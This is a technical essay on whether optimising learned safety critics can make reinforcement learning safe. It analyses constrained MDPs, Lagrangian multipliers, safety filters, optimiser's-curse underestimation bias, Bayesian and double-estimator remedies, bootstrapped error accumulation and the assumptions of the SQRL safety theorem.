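# Can optimising a learned risk criterion make reinforcement learning safe?

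## Learned risk criteria and what it means to ensure safety

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, by trial and reward. At each step the agent observes a state $s$ (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed), takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$, and moves to a new state. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards from the current step onward, with the reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

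Expected return is an average, so a policy with a high expected return can still do badly in some cases. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives an example from Matthias Heger (1994) in which one policy returns 311 on average and another 310, leaving out a small discounted term that both share. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first policy, even though its worst-case return is only 44, while the second still returns 310 in its worst case. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as covering problems where the agent should maximise expected return but must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints, during learning, in use, or both.

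### The constrained decision problem

The usual way to express safety is a second number, the cost $c(s,a)$. The environment or a human labeller assigns it to unsafe events, and it stays separate from the reward. A constrained Markov decision process asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

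"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and $d$ is the cost limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that may take any route to a charging station, provided that the trip uses less energy than the battery holds.

One could instead subtract a fixed penalty for unsafe states from the reward, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat and found that an ordinary algorithm with a penalty did about as well as their constrained method when the penalty weight suited the task. The right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to pick it beforehand, whereas a designer can state in advance what a limit $d$ means.

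Nobody hands the agent the expected future cost of an action, however. It has to estimate that cost from experience, usually with a neural network, the safety critic. Write $Q_c(s,a)$ for the true risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Depending on the method, this is an expected future cost or a probability of future failure. The learned risk criterion is then

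$$\hat Q_c(s,a)=Q_c(s,a)+\varepsilon(s,a),$$

where $\varepsilon(s,a)$ is the approximation error. When it is negative, the action looks safer than it is.

### Three ways to act on the estimate

The most direct way to use a learned risk criterion is to have the agent take the available action with the lowest $\hat Q_c$, or maximise a weighted combination of return and risk. If the agent only minimises risk, its choice depends only on how $\hat Q_c$ ranks the actions. The same error in every action's estimate therefore doesn't affect the choice, but a small error that differs between two actions can reverse it.

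Alternatively, the agent treats the estimate as a constraint. Algorithms commonly do this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, a penalty weight that adjusts itself. Let $\hat J_r$ and $\hat J_c$ be the estimated expected return and expected cost of the whole policy. Training alternates between improving the policy on

$$\hat J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(\hat J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

and updating the weight, for instance by

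$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

with a small step size $\eta$. If the estimated cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ grows and unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive for the policy; if the estimate lies below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks. Here the absolute value of the estimate matters as well as the ranking. Suppose the limit is 25, the true cost 27 and the estimate 24. The weight ought to rise, and it falls. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw the contrast with reward: a reward estimate far from the truth can still improve the policy if it ranks actions correctly, whereas a slight error in the cost estimate can push the multiplier in exactly the wrong direction.

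A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes before the agent takes it, and allows it only if the estimated risk is low enough. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) built such a filter from a critic that predicts the probability of a future failure. The policy proposes several actions, the filter removes those with an estimated risk above a threshold, and the agent draws from the rest. If none remain, the agent again minimises estimated risk by taking the candidate with the lowest estimate. In one simulated task, the agent had to reach a goal past two lava pits while random noise disturbed its movements. With a threshold of 0.05 it took the long way round, and with 0.2 it went straight between the pits.

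An error in a filter's risk estimate matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, an action with a true failure probability of 0.08 and an error of −0.04 is estimated at 0.04 and passes. The same error on an action with a true probability of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.46, so the filter still blocks it.

Many systems combine these uses. Srinivasan and colleagues put a multiplier in the training objective and add a filter. Both rely on the same critic, so a mistake in the critic affects the policy in two ways.

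### Where the approximation error comes from

When failures are rare, a model has few examples from which to learn about them. If one moment in a thousand is unsafe, a predictor that always answers "safe" is right 99.9% of the time but misses every unsafe moment. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026) identifies this imbalance as a key challenge in monitoring drones and other computer-controlled machines. As the policy improves, new examples of failure become even rarer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) therefore stores unsafe experience in a separate buffer and keeps replaying it to the critic. This preserves old failures but cannot supply kinds of failure that have never happened. *EigenSafe* (2025) acknowledges a related weakness in its safety estimator, which may struggle to distinguish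 a safe region from one where it has little data.

More data does not remove every error. A network has a finite number of parameters and uses the same ones for all states, so it tends to smooth over sharp changes. For example, the risk jumps within a centimetre at the edge of a table, and a model that smooths out this jump will rate some fatal positions as fairly safe.

Critics also learn partly from their own output. A failure may come hundreds of steps after the action that caused it, and waiting for each outcome is slow. The critic of Srinivasan and colleagues instead uses a target that looks one step ahead:

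$$\text{target}(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure state}\\ \gamma\,\hat Q_c(s',a') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the next action. Only failure states bring in outside information. Everywhere else the critic learns from its own estimate of the next step, and if that estimate is too low, the error passes backwards. The error need not always be optimistic. Srinivasan and colleagues noted that data from an early, reckless policy makes even a careful action look dangerous, because reckless actions followed it. They trained the critic on the behaviour of the filtered policy for that reason.

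Finally, the labels can be wrong. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls learning constraints from human feedback error-prone because people find it hard to communicate constraints that are conditional, nonlinear or seldom relevant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the threshold $d$ as well as the cost function from human preferences, so both sides of the inequality contain errors.

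### Three gaps between a low estimate and little harm

Approximation error is only one reason why a low number might go together with a bad outcome. Suppose, generously, that one could measure harm in the same units as cost. Let $\hat J$ be the estimated cost of a policy, $J$ its true expected cost in training, $H$ the harm it does under training conditions and $H'$ the harm it does in use. Then

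$$H'-\hat J=(J-\hat J)+(H-J)+(H'-H).$$

The difference $J-\hat J$ separates the estimate from the true cost. Better critics and cautious estimates address it.

$H-J$ is the gap between the recorded cost and actual harm. Mestres and colleagues gave their walking humanoid a cost for leaving a safe set, which they defined by the height of its base, its tilt and its balance over its feet. These measures are sensible for preventing falls, but a robot that walked upright into a bystander would incur no cost, and a perfect critic would correctly predict zero. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that designers may specify a constraint incompletely.

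$H'-H$ comes from the difference between training and use. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained insulin-control policies on simulated diabetes patients and found that policies that satisfied the constraints in training frequently violated safety requirements on new patients. The difference can also come from how engineers use the critic. According to *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a critic trained on data from a cautious safety policy has few examples of the task policy's actions, which it must evaluate when used as a filter.

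The three terms can offset one another, so a good result in use does not prove that each is small.

### What "ensure" can mean

A claim that a method ensures safety can mean at least four things. Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a cost of 1 for every second of contact with a person, with no discounting and a limit of $d=0.1$ per shift. Policy A brushes against somebody for one second in one shift out of ten. Policy B pins a person against a shelf for ten seconds in one shift out of 100 and touches nobody in the other 99.

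| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per shift at most 0.1 | met (0.1) | met (0.1) |
| Contact in at most 2% of shifts | broken (10%) | met (1%) |
| No contact, ever | broken | broken |

Both policies satisfy the safety constraint, but both hurt people, B probably far worse. Ten seconds against a shelf may do much more than ten times the harm of a brush, which is again the gap between cost and harm. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks constraints in three levels, from highest to lowest: those that hold at every step, those that hold with a given probability, and those that the method merely encourages. It assigns a limit on expected total cost to the lowest level.

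The average and the per-episode probability are related, though. If every unsafe step costs 1, then

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step})\le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}],$$

so an average limit of 0.02 does guarantee contact in at most 2% of shifts. The converse fails: policy B meets the 2% requirement with an average of 0.1. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly call the average version a conservative approximation of the other. Mestres and colleagues used it in their experiments because constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was so sparse. Discounting weakens the link. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start, and a limit on discounted cost may barely register it.

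Confidence describes what the designer knows about a policy, which is separate from how the policy behaves. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability over the randomness of learning, that every policy the method selects for execution keeps its expected cost below $d$. This guarantee covers the average cost, so a single run can still exceed the limit. In a clinical setting, *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) distinguishes confidence from the permitted rate of violations, where a violation means that a new treatment does much worse than standard care would have done for the same patient. The designer chooses how often a violation may occur, for instance in 1% of cases. But nobody observes how the patient would have fared under standard care, so the method needs an interval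 for that outcome, and the interval has its own probability of missing the truth. Using a single best estimate instead can push violations above the permitted rate.

In the strictest sense, ensuring safety means that no failure ever occurs. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends this standard where one violation is catastrophic, as in car collisions or the voltage limits of a power grid, but notes that it requires an accurate model and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. A learned risk criterion cannot guarantee this on its own if its error has no known bound. Whichever sense of safety is used, it also matters when the guarantee begins. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim to be safe throughout training from those that guarantee safety only once training has converged.

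### The central question

An agent that searches for low estimated risk will generally find it. When is the actual risk low as well?

The best reason to expect that optimising a learned risk criterion can make reinforcement learning safe is a theorem by Mestres and colleagues. They prove that, under conditions on step sizes and smoothness, a policy that starts out safe will, with high probability, stay close to the safety limit throughout training. It exceeds the limit by at most a term that depends on the bias of the estimates, plus a sampling error that shrinks as the agent collects more runs. A designer who knows how large this excess can be can tighten the limit by the same amount, but Mestres and colleagues say they have no tight bounds on the biases in their own experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove safety, but they assume an exact critic and training data covering everything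 the agent later meets, assumptions they make for the proof "but not in our experiments".

The best reason for doubt is that optimisation tends to select actions whose risk the model underestimates, so a criterion can be accurate on average but wrong about the actions the agent chooses. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated cost as a key factor in existing algorithms' constraint violations during training.

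## How choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk favours underestimates

Suppose a safety critic's errors cancel out on average. If an agent acted at random, the risk estimates for its actions would be too high about as often as too low, but if it always takes the action with the lowest estimate, they will mostly be too low. An action can have the lowest estimate because it is safe or because the critic underestimates its risk, and often both are partly true.

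### The inequality

Fix a state $s$ and suppose that the error $\varepsilon(s,a)$ has mean zero for every action. (The mean is over repetitions of the training: imagine fitting the critic many times on fresh data.) The lowest estimate cannot exceed the estimate for any particular action $a$, so

$$\min_{a'}\hat Q_c(s,a')\le \hat Q_c(s,a).$$

The average of the right-hand side is the true risk $Q_c(s,a)$. Since this holds for every action, it holds for the safest one:

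$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a \hat Q_c(s,a)\big]\le \min_a Q_c(s,a).$$

The argument holds whatever the shape of the error distribution and whether or not the errors are independent. The inequality is strict whenever another action has some chance of getting a lower risk estimate than the safest action.

Now let $\hat a$ be the action the agent picks. Its true risk cannot lie below the minimum, which gives

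$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_c(s,\hat a)\big]\le \min_a Q_c(s,a)\le \mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s,\hat a)\big].$$

The chosen action's estimated risk is therefore too low for two reasons. It is below the lowest true risk among the available actions, and the chosen action may not be the safest one. The underestimation bias is the difference between the chosen action's true risk and its estimated risk.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the equivalent bias for rewards, where the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. If $n$ actions are equally good and their errors are independent and uniform between $-e$ and $e$, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by $e(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average, before discounting. That is a third of $e$ with two actions and 82% of it with ten. When the agent picks the lowest estimated risk instead,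 the same formula gives the average underestimate. The bias is largest when all actions are equally good, and it vanishes when the best action is so much better that its range of error doesn't overlap with the next one's. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, than in games with few good moves. By the same reasoning, a robot should underestimate risk more in an open room with many similar options than in a place with only one safe way forward.

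Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). A firm that makes unbiased estimates of the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should still expect it to be worth less than estimated. With three equally good projects and independent normal errors, the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the error.

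The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their simulation contained a mistake. For true values one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54. A short calculation suggests that the old figures covered only the gap between the highest estimate and the best true value, which is the first half of the chain above. The corrected figures also include the loss from picking a project that isn't the best. With true values three standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07, and the firm picks the best project 98% of the time.

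### Many equally risky actions

Suppose every action has a true failure probability of 0.10, and each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. A safety filter passes actions whose estimated failure probability is below 0.05.

| Number of actions | Average of the lowest estimate | Shortfall in standard deviations | Chance that at least one action passes |
|---|---|---|---|
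| 10 | 0.054 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 3.2 | almost 100% |

The action with the lowest estimate fails 10% of the time in every row, but with 1,000 actions the agent would expect it to fail only about 0.3% of the time. In about a third of cases, normally distributed noise pushes this lowest estimate below zero, where a real critic would cut it off at zero. Yet testing this critic on randomly chosen actions would reveal no bias, and a single action picked before seeing the estimates would wrongly pass only 4.8% of the time.

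The shortfall grows slowly, by less than one standard deviation when the number of actions increases tenfold. This assumes that the critic's errors are normally distributed. If the critic occasionally makes very large errors, a search over more actions will find them sooner.

If a filter removes actions whose estimated risk is too high, and the agent then maximises reward, the choice can still favour underestimates. Suppose that a state offers ten of these risky actions and ninety that are truly safe, and that the risky ones have the highest rewards. The agent takes a risky action whenever at least one of the ten passes the filter, which happens 39% of the time. The ninety safe actions don't lower this figure, because their rewards are lower. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in choosing between policies, where a designer estimates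 the risk of several candidates and deploys the most aggressively optimised one that still looks safe. This favours policies whose estimates understate their risk.

### Correlated and uneven errors

The errors of a neural network are rarely independent. The critic uses the same parameters for similar actions, so if it underestimates the risk of a left turn of 30 degrees, it probably underestimates the risk of one of 31 degrees too. If the errors of any two actions have correlation $\rho$, each error can be split into a part common to all actions and a part of its own, and only the second part affects which action has the lowest estimate. The expected shortfall is therefore $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent errors. With 100 actions and $\rho=0.9$, the lowest estimate averages about 0.076 instead of 0.025, and the chance that at least one action passes drops from 99% to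 about 18%.

With $\rho=1$ there is no selection bias, but the error common to all actions remains, and in 4.8% of cases the filter passes every action at once. An agent that relies on the filter has no protection in those cases, though one that only ranks actions wouldn't be affected.

Errors may also differ in size between actions, and choosing the lowest estimate then tends to favour actions whose risk is poorly estimated. Suppose one familiar action has a true failure probability of 0.08, which the critic estimates to within about 0.005, and twenty unfamiliar actions have a true probability of 0.12, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.05. The lowest estimate belongs to an unfamiliar action about 99% of the time. The agent then not only underestimates its risk but also accepts a 12% risk when 8% was available.

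With continuous actions, such as steering angles or motor torques, nobody compares a list of estimates. The policy moves a small step in the direction that lowers the estimated cost. Gao and colleagues, in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, carry over an argument from reward learning to this case. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy after a step that follows the learned critic, and $\pi$ the policy after a step that follows the true cost. Then, on average and for small enough steps,

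$$\hat Q_c(\hat\pi)\le \hat Q_c(\pi)\le Q_c(\pi)\le Q_c(\hat\pi).$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each policy does at least as well as the other on the cost it was updated to reduce. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not already overestimate the cost of $\pi$. The result is therefore weaker than the one for a list of actions, because a critic with a large enough upward bias could still not underestimate any cost after the step.

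### Why a limit tolerates less error than a ranking

An underestimate that doesn't change the ranking of actions can still move the Lagrange multiplier in the wrong direction. In Wu and colleagues' formulation, the ideal multiplier for a fixed policy is infinite if the estimated cost exceeds the limit and zero otherwise, so an arbitrarily small error near the limit can switch it between the two.

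In practice the multiplier moves in small steps, which softens the jump, but a lasting bias still matters. The update adds $\eta(\hat J_c-d)$ at each step, so a positive multiplier comes to rest only when $\hat J_c=d$. If the critic underestimates the policy's cost by a steady amount $b$, then at that point

$$J_c=\hat J_c+b=d+b .$$

The true cost settles above the limit by exactly the size of the bias. If the limit is 25 and the estimate is 3 too low, training that appears to have converged to the limit has a true cost of 28. Random errors that average out over the updates would do much less harm, but selecting the action with the lowest estimated risk skews the errors towards underestimation.

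### Measured underestimation

In an early measurement of this bias, Wu and colleagues trained SAC-Lag on two simulated control tasks. SAC-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that learns from stored experience. During training, they paused to run the current policy for 100 test episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly. They attributed the bias partly to minimising over noisy estimates and partly to the stored experience, much of which comes from older policies that behaved differently.

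Old data cannot fully explain the underestimation. Gao and colleagues ran a similar comparison, with 1,000 episodes per measurement, on two algorithms that learn from data the current policy has just collected. CPO restricts how far each update may change the policy, and PID Lagrangian uses a rule from control engineering to damp swings in the multiplier. Both consistently underestimated the cost by a wide margin across several environments.

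These measurements establish that the estimates are too low for the policies being trained, but they are weaker evidence about why. Rare failures, smoothing at the edge of a danger zone, or a critic that lags behind a policy whose cost is rising would all produce the same gap. One could isolate the effect of selection by comparing the critic's error on the actions the policy chose with its error on other actions in the same states. If selection causes the underestimates, the error should be clearly more negative on the chosen actions.

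Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, provide closer evidence, because the true cost of every option in their experiment is known. They studied how to choose a treatment strategy under a budget. Their main test used a simulator of sepsis patients and 21 strategies of differing intensity, with cost measured as the number of treatments given. The simple rule picks the strategy with the best estimated outcome among those whose estimated average cost fits the budget. Kim and Jang computed the true outcomes and costs by simulation, added random errors of 15%, and applied the rule to the resulting estimates.

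With a budget of four treatments, the chosen strategy's true average number of treatments exceeded the budget in 18.7% of cases. With a budget of 20, this happened in 4.1% of cases. Averaged over all budgets, the rate was 8.0% with 21 candidate strategies and 4.6% with seven. This fits the prediction that more candidates give more chances for error, but the set of 21 also contained more strategies close to the budget, which are easier to misjudge.

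When Kim and Jang raised the errors in both outcome and cost from zero to 30%, overruns fell from 12.8% to 6.8%. (Some overruns occurred even at zero because the simulated costs had sampling error of their own.) Cost errors alone raised the rate to 14.0%, whereas outcome errors alone lowered it to 6.3%. Outcome errors reduce overruns because the strategies with the best outcomes tend to have costs right at the budget, and an agent that can't tell which outcomes are best picks those strategies less often. Optimising for the outcome therefore contributes to overruns, even though the error that matters is in the cost. Improving the reward model without changing the safety critic could make an agent less safe.

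Kim and Jang then replaced the artificial errors with predictors trained on data. In a tumour simulation, one predictor underestimated the cost by 14.3% on average, and the simple rule exceeded the budget in 10% of cases. Another overestimated it by 8.9% on average, and the rule never exceeded the budget. In a third setting, built on records of intensive-care patients, a predictor underestimated the cost by only 5.3% on average but led to overruns in 96.7% of cases. Its errors largely cancelled in the average, but they ranged from 28% too low for four neighbouring strategies to 79% too high for another. With this predictor, even a more cautious rule that limits the estimated probability of an overrun chose an over-budget strategy in 11.7% of cases.

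More data helped in the sepsis simulator, where the predictor counted how often patients moved from one state to another. Overruns fell from 18.6% with 1,000 patient histories to 2.9% with 5,000. In the tumour simulation, more data did not reduce overruns because the predictor's bias came from the model and persisted at every sample size. Kim and Jang's rule chooses once among complete treatment plans. An agent that chooses at every step has many more opportunities to select an option whose risk is underestimated, though its options may also be more alike.

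### The Bayesian reply

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to keep optimising but treat each estimate as evidence about the true value. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the true values, and a model of how the estimates scatter around them. Bayes' rule combines these with the estimates to give a posterior distribution, and the analyst chooses by its mean. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) presents this remedy as "rather straightforward".

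A posterior mean $m_a$ is the expected true risk of action $a$ given *all* the estimates the agent has seen. Those estimates also determine the choice $\hat a$, so the expected true risk of the chosen action is $m_{\hat a}$. If the prior and the error model are correct, selection therefore adds no bias, contrary to some readers of Muehlhauser's essay, who objected that the adjusted numbers are only new estimates that the next choice would bias again.

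For normal distributions the adjustment is simple. If the true risks have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the estimates have independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$m_a=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat Q_c(s,a)-\mu).$$

When all actions share the same prior and the same size of error, the adjustment pulls every estimate towards the mean without changing their order, so it makes no difference to an agent that only ranks actions. It can still change which actions a constraint allows. With $\mu=0.10$ and $\tau=\sigma=0.03$, the adjustment raises an estimate of 0.025 to 0.0625, so a filter with a threshold of 0.05 blocks an action it would otherwise have allowed.

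The difficulty is that the prior may not be correct. If the designer believes the true risks vary more than they do and sets $\tau=0.06$, the same estimate becomes 0.04 and the action passes. It also matters which risks the prior describes. In a state where most actions are safe, say with $\mu=0.02$ and $\tau=0.03$, an estimate of 0.075 becomes 0.0475, so the Bayesian filter passes an action that the plain filter would have blocked. Passing it is right if the action is an ordinary member of the group, but could be disastrous if it is the one action of a different kind.

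*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) states that the bias vanishes if the true values come from a *known* distribution. One can try to learn that distribution from the estimates themselves with a hierarchical model. Gelman (2026) writes in *The optimizer's curse* that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one of his own both used this idea. In the example with 100 equally risky actions, the estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the designer knows that noise alone accounts for 0.03, they can infer that the true risks hardly differ, and the model moves all the estimates back to about 0.10.

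But the designer has to know the size of the noise. The model also has to include correlations between errors, since adjusting each action separately ignores an error common to all of them. An agent whose policy keeps changing will also meet states and actions to which the old prior no longer applies. A safety critic trained in the usual way outputs one fitted number, and nothing in its training makes this the posterior mean under a correct prior. The Bayesian reply therefore shows that the curse is avoidable in principle, but gives little reason to think that an ordinary critic avoids it.

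### Choosing with one critic and checking with another

A more mechanical remedy needs no prior. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed a double estimator, in which one set of estimates chooses the action and a separate set supplies its value. If the errors of the two sets are independent, choosing an action with the first set does not bias the second set's estimate towards optimism. The chosen action may not be the best one, so the method can err on the cautious side, underestimating the maximum for rewards or overestimating the minimum for risk.

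In the example with 100 equally risky actions, critic A picks an action that it rates at about 0.025, and critic B rates the same action at 0.10 on average. B wrongly passes it only 4.8% of the time. The rate is this low because B checks only one action. If the agent can search all the candidates for one that both critics pass, it finds one about 20% of the time, because the search then selects for B's errors as well as A's. Separate critics also have to split the available data, so each one is noisier than a single critic trained on all of it would be.

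In deep reinforcement learning, the second set of estimates often comes from a delayed copy of the network being trained, called the target network. Gao and colleagues note that this helps less in actor-critic methods, in which a separate network represents the policy and learns from the critic. The policy changes slowly, so the current and delayed estimates stay close and share most of their errors. If the errors of A and B have correlation $\rho$ and equal size, B retains a fraction $\rho$ of the selection bias. With $\rho=0.9$, B's estimate for the chosen action would average about 0.032, hardly better than the 0.025 from A alone. Independently initialised critics trained on the same data may differ more, but they will still share any errors that come from the data. Actor-critic methods therefore commonly train two critics and use the more cautious estimate, which deliberately introduces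 a bias in the other direction instead of trying to remove the original one.

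## How errors add up over many steps and when a policy can exploit them

Selecting the action with the lowest risk estimate makes a single decision look safer than it is. A safety critic also learns the risk of an action largely from its own estimate for the next step, so an error that hardly matters in one update can grow over an episode as the critic passes it back from state to state.

### How an error passes backwards

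Take a fixed policy and a critic that estimates the discounted probability of a future failure, trained with the update that Srinivasan and colleagues used. In a failure state the true risk is 1. Everywhere else it satisfies

$$Q_c(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big],$$

where the average runs over the next state $s'$ and the policy's next action $a'$. Training pushes the critic to satisfy the same equation with its own estimates on both sides, but a network never fits it exactly. If $u(s,a)$ is the remaining misfit, then

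$$\hat Q_c(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_c(s',a')\big]+u(s,a).$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a rule for the approximation error:

$$\varepsilon(s,a)=u(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon(s',a')\big].$$

The error for an action is the misfit of its own update plus the discounted average error of the next step. Suppose that no misfit exceeds $e$ in either direction, and let $M$ be the largest error anywhere. Then $M\le e+\gamma M$, and therefore

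$$M\le\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $e=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the total error can reach 0.1. An action with a true risk of 0.14 could then get an estimate of 0.04 and pass a filter with a threshold of 0.05.

An error this large requires misfits of the same sign along the whole path. If the misfits were independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.001, the accumulated error along a long path would have a standard deviation of only about 0.007. The misfits may well have the same sign when failures are rare, because a network trained on few failures tends to predict too little risk in many states at once.

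Many critics also use the lowest estimate at the next state instead of the estimate for the policy's own next action. The bound still holds, because the error in the minimum is no larger than the biggest error among the actions. But the selection effect now occurs in every update, so the estimate the critic passes back is already too low on average.

### Small risks at every step

Risk also accumulates over many steps, even if the critic is exact. A robot with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step gets through 1,000 steps with probability $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$, so it fails in about 63% of episodes of that length. To keep the failure rate at 1% over 1,000 steps, the chance of failing at each step would have to be about one in 100,000. A filter that looks only one step ahead therefore needs a far stricter threshold than the target failure rate for the whole episode.

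A critic that looks further ahead is meant to add these chances up, and the discount factor determines how far it looks. If the chance of failure is a constant $p$ per step, the exact discounted risk is $\gamma p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. For the robot with $p=0.001$ this gives:

| Discount factor | Exact discounted risk | Largest accumulated error with $e=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0023 | 0.0033 |
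| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The robot fails in 63% of 1,000-step episodes in every row. A lower discount factor reduces the possible error, but it also reduces the discounted risk that the critic is supposed to detect, and by a similar factor.

The two columns are close because a critic that has never seen this failure, and outputs zero in every ordinary state, has a misfit of only $\gamma p$ in each update. That is less than 0.001, yet the critic's estimate leaves out the entire risk. A small misfit per update is therefore reassuring only if it is small compared with the failure chance per step.

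### The SQRL theorem and its assumptions

SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning; Srinivasan et al., 2020) is an early example of using a critic as a filter, and its safety proof makes the necessary assumptions explicit. The agent first learns an easy task in an environment where failures do no damage, while the critic learns to predict later failures. During this phase, the agent tries actions whose estimated risk is just below a threshold $\kappa$, so that the critic learns where the boundary is. The agent then learns a harder task with the filter switched on. The filter sets the probability of every action with an estimated risk above $\kappa$ to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion.

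The theorem guarantees that every policy in the second phase has a discounted failure probability below $\kappa$. It assumes an exact critic and training data that cover everything the agent later meets. It also assumes that every safe state has an action with some chance of leading to another safe state, and that the probability of an action leading directly to a given failure state is either zero or greater than $\kappa$.

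The assumption about failure chances is very strong. Leaving the discount aside, it implies that an exact critic gives every action that could fail at the next step a risk above the threshold. The filter removes all such actions, and an agent that never takes one never fails. Under these assumptions, then, the failure rate should be zero and not just below $\kappa$. (The discount opens a small gap. With the default discount factor of 0.7, a 12% chance of immediate failure counts as 0.084 and passes the default threshold of 0.1.)

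In the navigation experiment, the agent fell into a lava pit about 1% of the time. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell around 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4. The filter helped considerably, since an unfiltered agent fell about three times as often, but the remaining falls mean that at least one of the theorem's assumptions did not hold. Random disturbances near a lava pit create small chances of falling in, which the theorem's assumptions rule out, and at the last moment before a fall, a legged robot has no action left that would prevent it.

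Without the assumption about failure chances, a limit on discounted risk guarantees little. At the default settings, a policy with a constant failure chance of 4.7% per step stays within the limit of 0.1. Episodes last 100 steps in the task where a robot hand rotates a cube, so such a policy would fail in more than 99% of episodes.

The critic in the experiments also differed from the one in the theorem. Srinivasan and colleagues collected its data with the filtered policy but computed its training targets using next actions from the unfiltered policy, because the early critic rejected most safe actions. The unfiltered policy takes more risks, so this choice should make the critic estimate higher risk and may have offset some underestimates.

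### A margin for critic error

Many newer filters estimate how bad the worst moment will be instead of how likely a failure is. A function $h(s)$ is positive when a state violates a constraint, for instance the distance in metres by which a robot has crossed a boundary. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the lowest peak value of $h$ that any policy can achieve after taking action $a$. If it is zero or less, the agent can still stay safe forever. Control theorists study this quantity under the name Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. A critic can learn it from the target

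$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}\hat Q_h(s',a')\big\}.$$

This update again uses the critic's estimate at the next state. Neither the maximum nor the minimum can increase the largest error, so the bound $e/(1-\gamma)$ applies here too. It limits how far the critic can be from the discounted version of the quantity, which differs somewhat from $Q_h$.

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, work out what one could do with a known error bound. Their method trains a policy to pursue reward where the critic's estimate is at most zero, and to reduce the worst violation where it sees no safe way forward. Suppose the estimate is within $m$ of the truth for every state and action that the method checks. If the method requires $\hat Q_h\le -m$ instead of $\hat Q_h\le 0$, then

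$$Q_h(s,a)\le\hat Q_h(s,a)+m\le 0,$$

and no unsafe action gets into the part of training that pursues reward.

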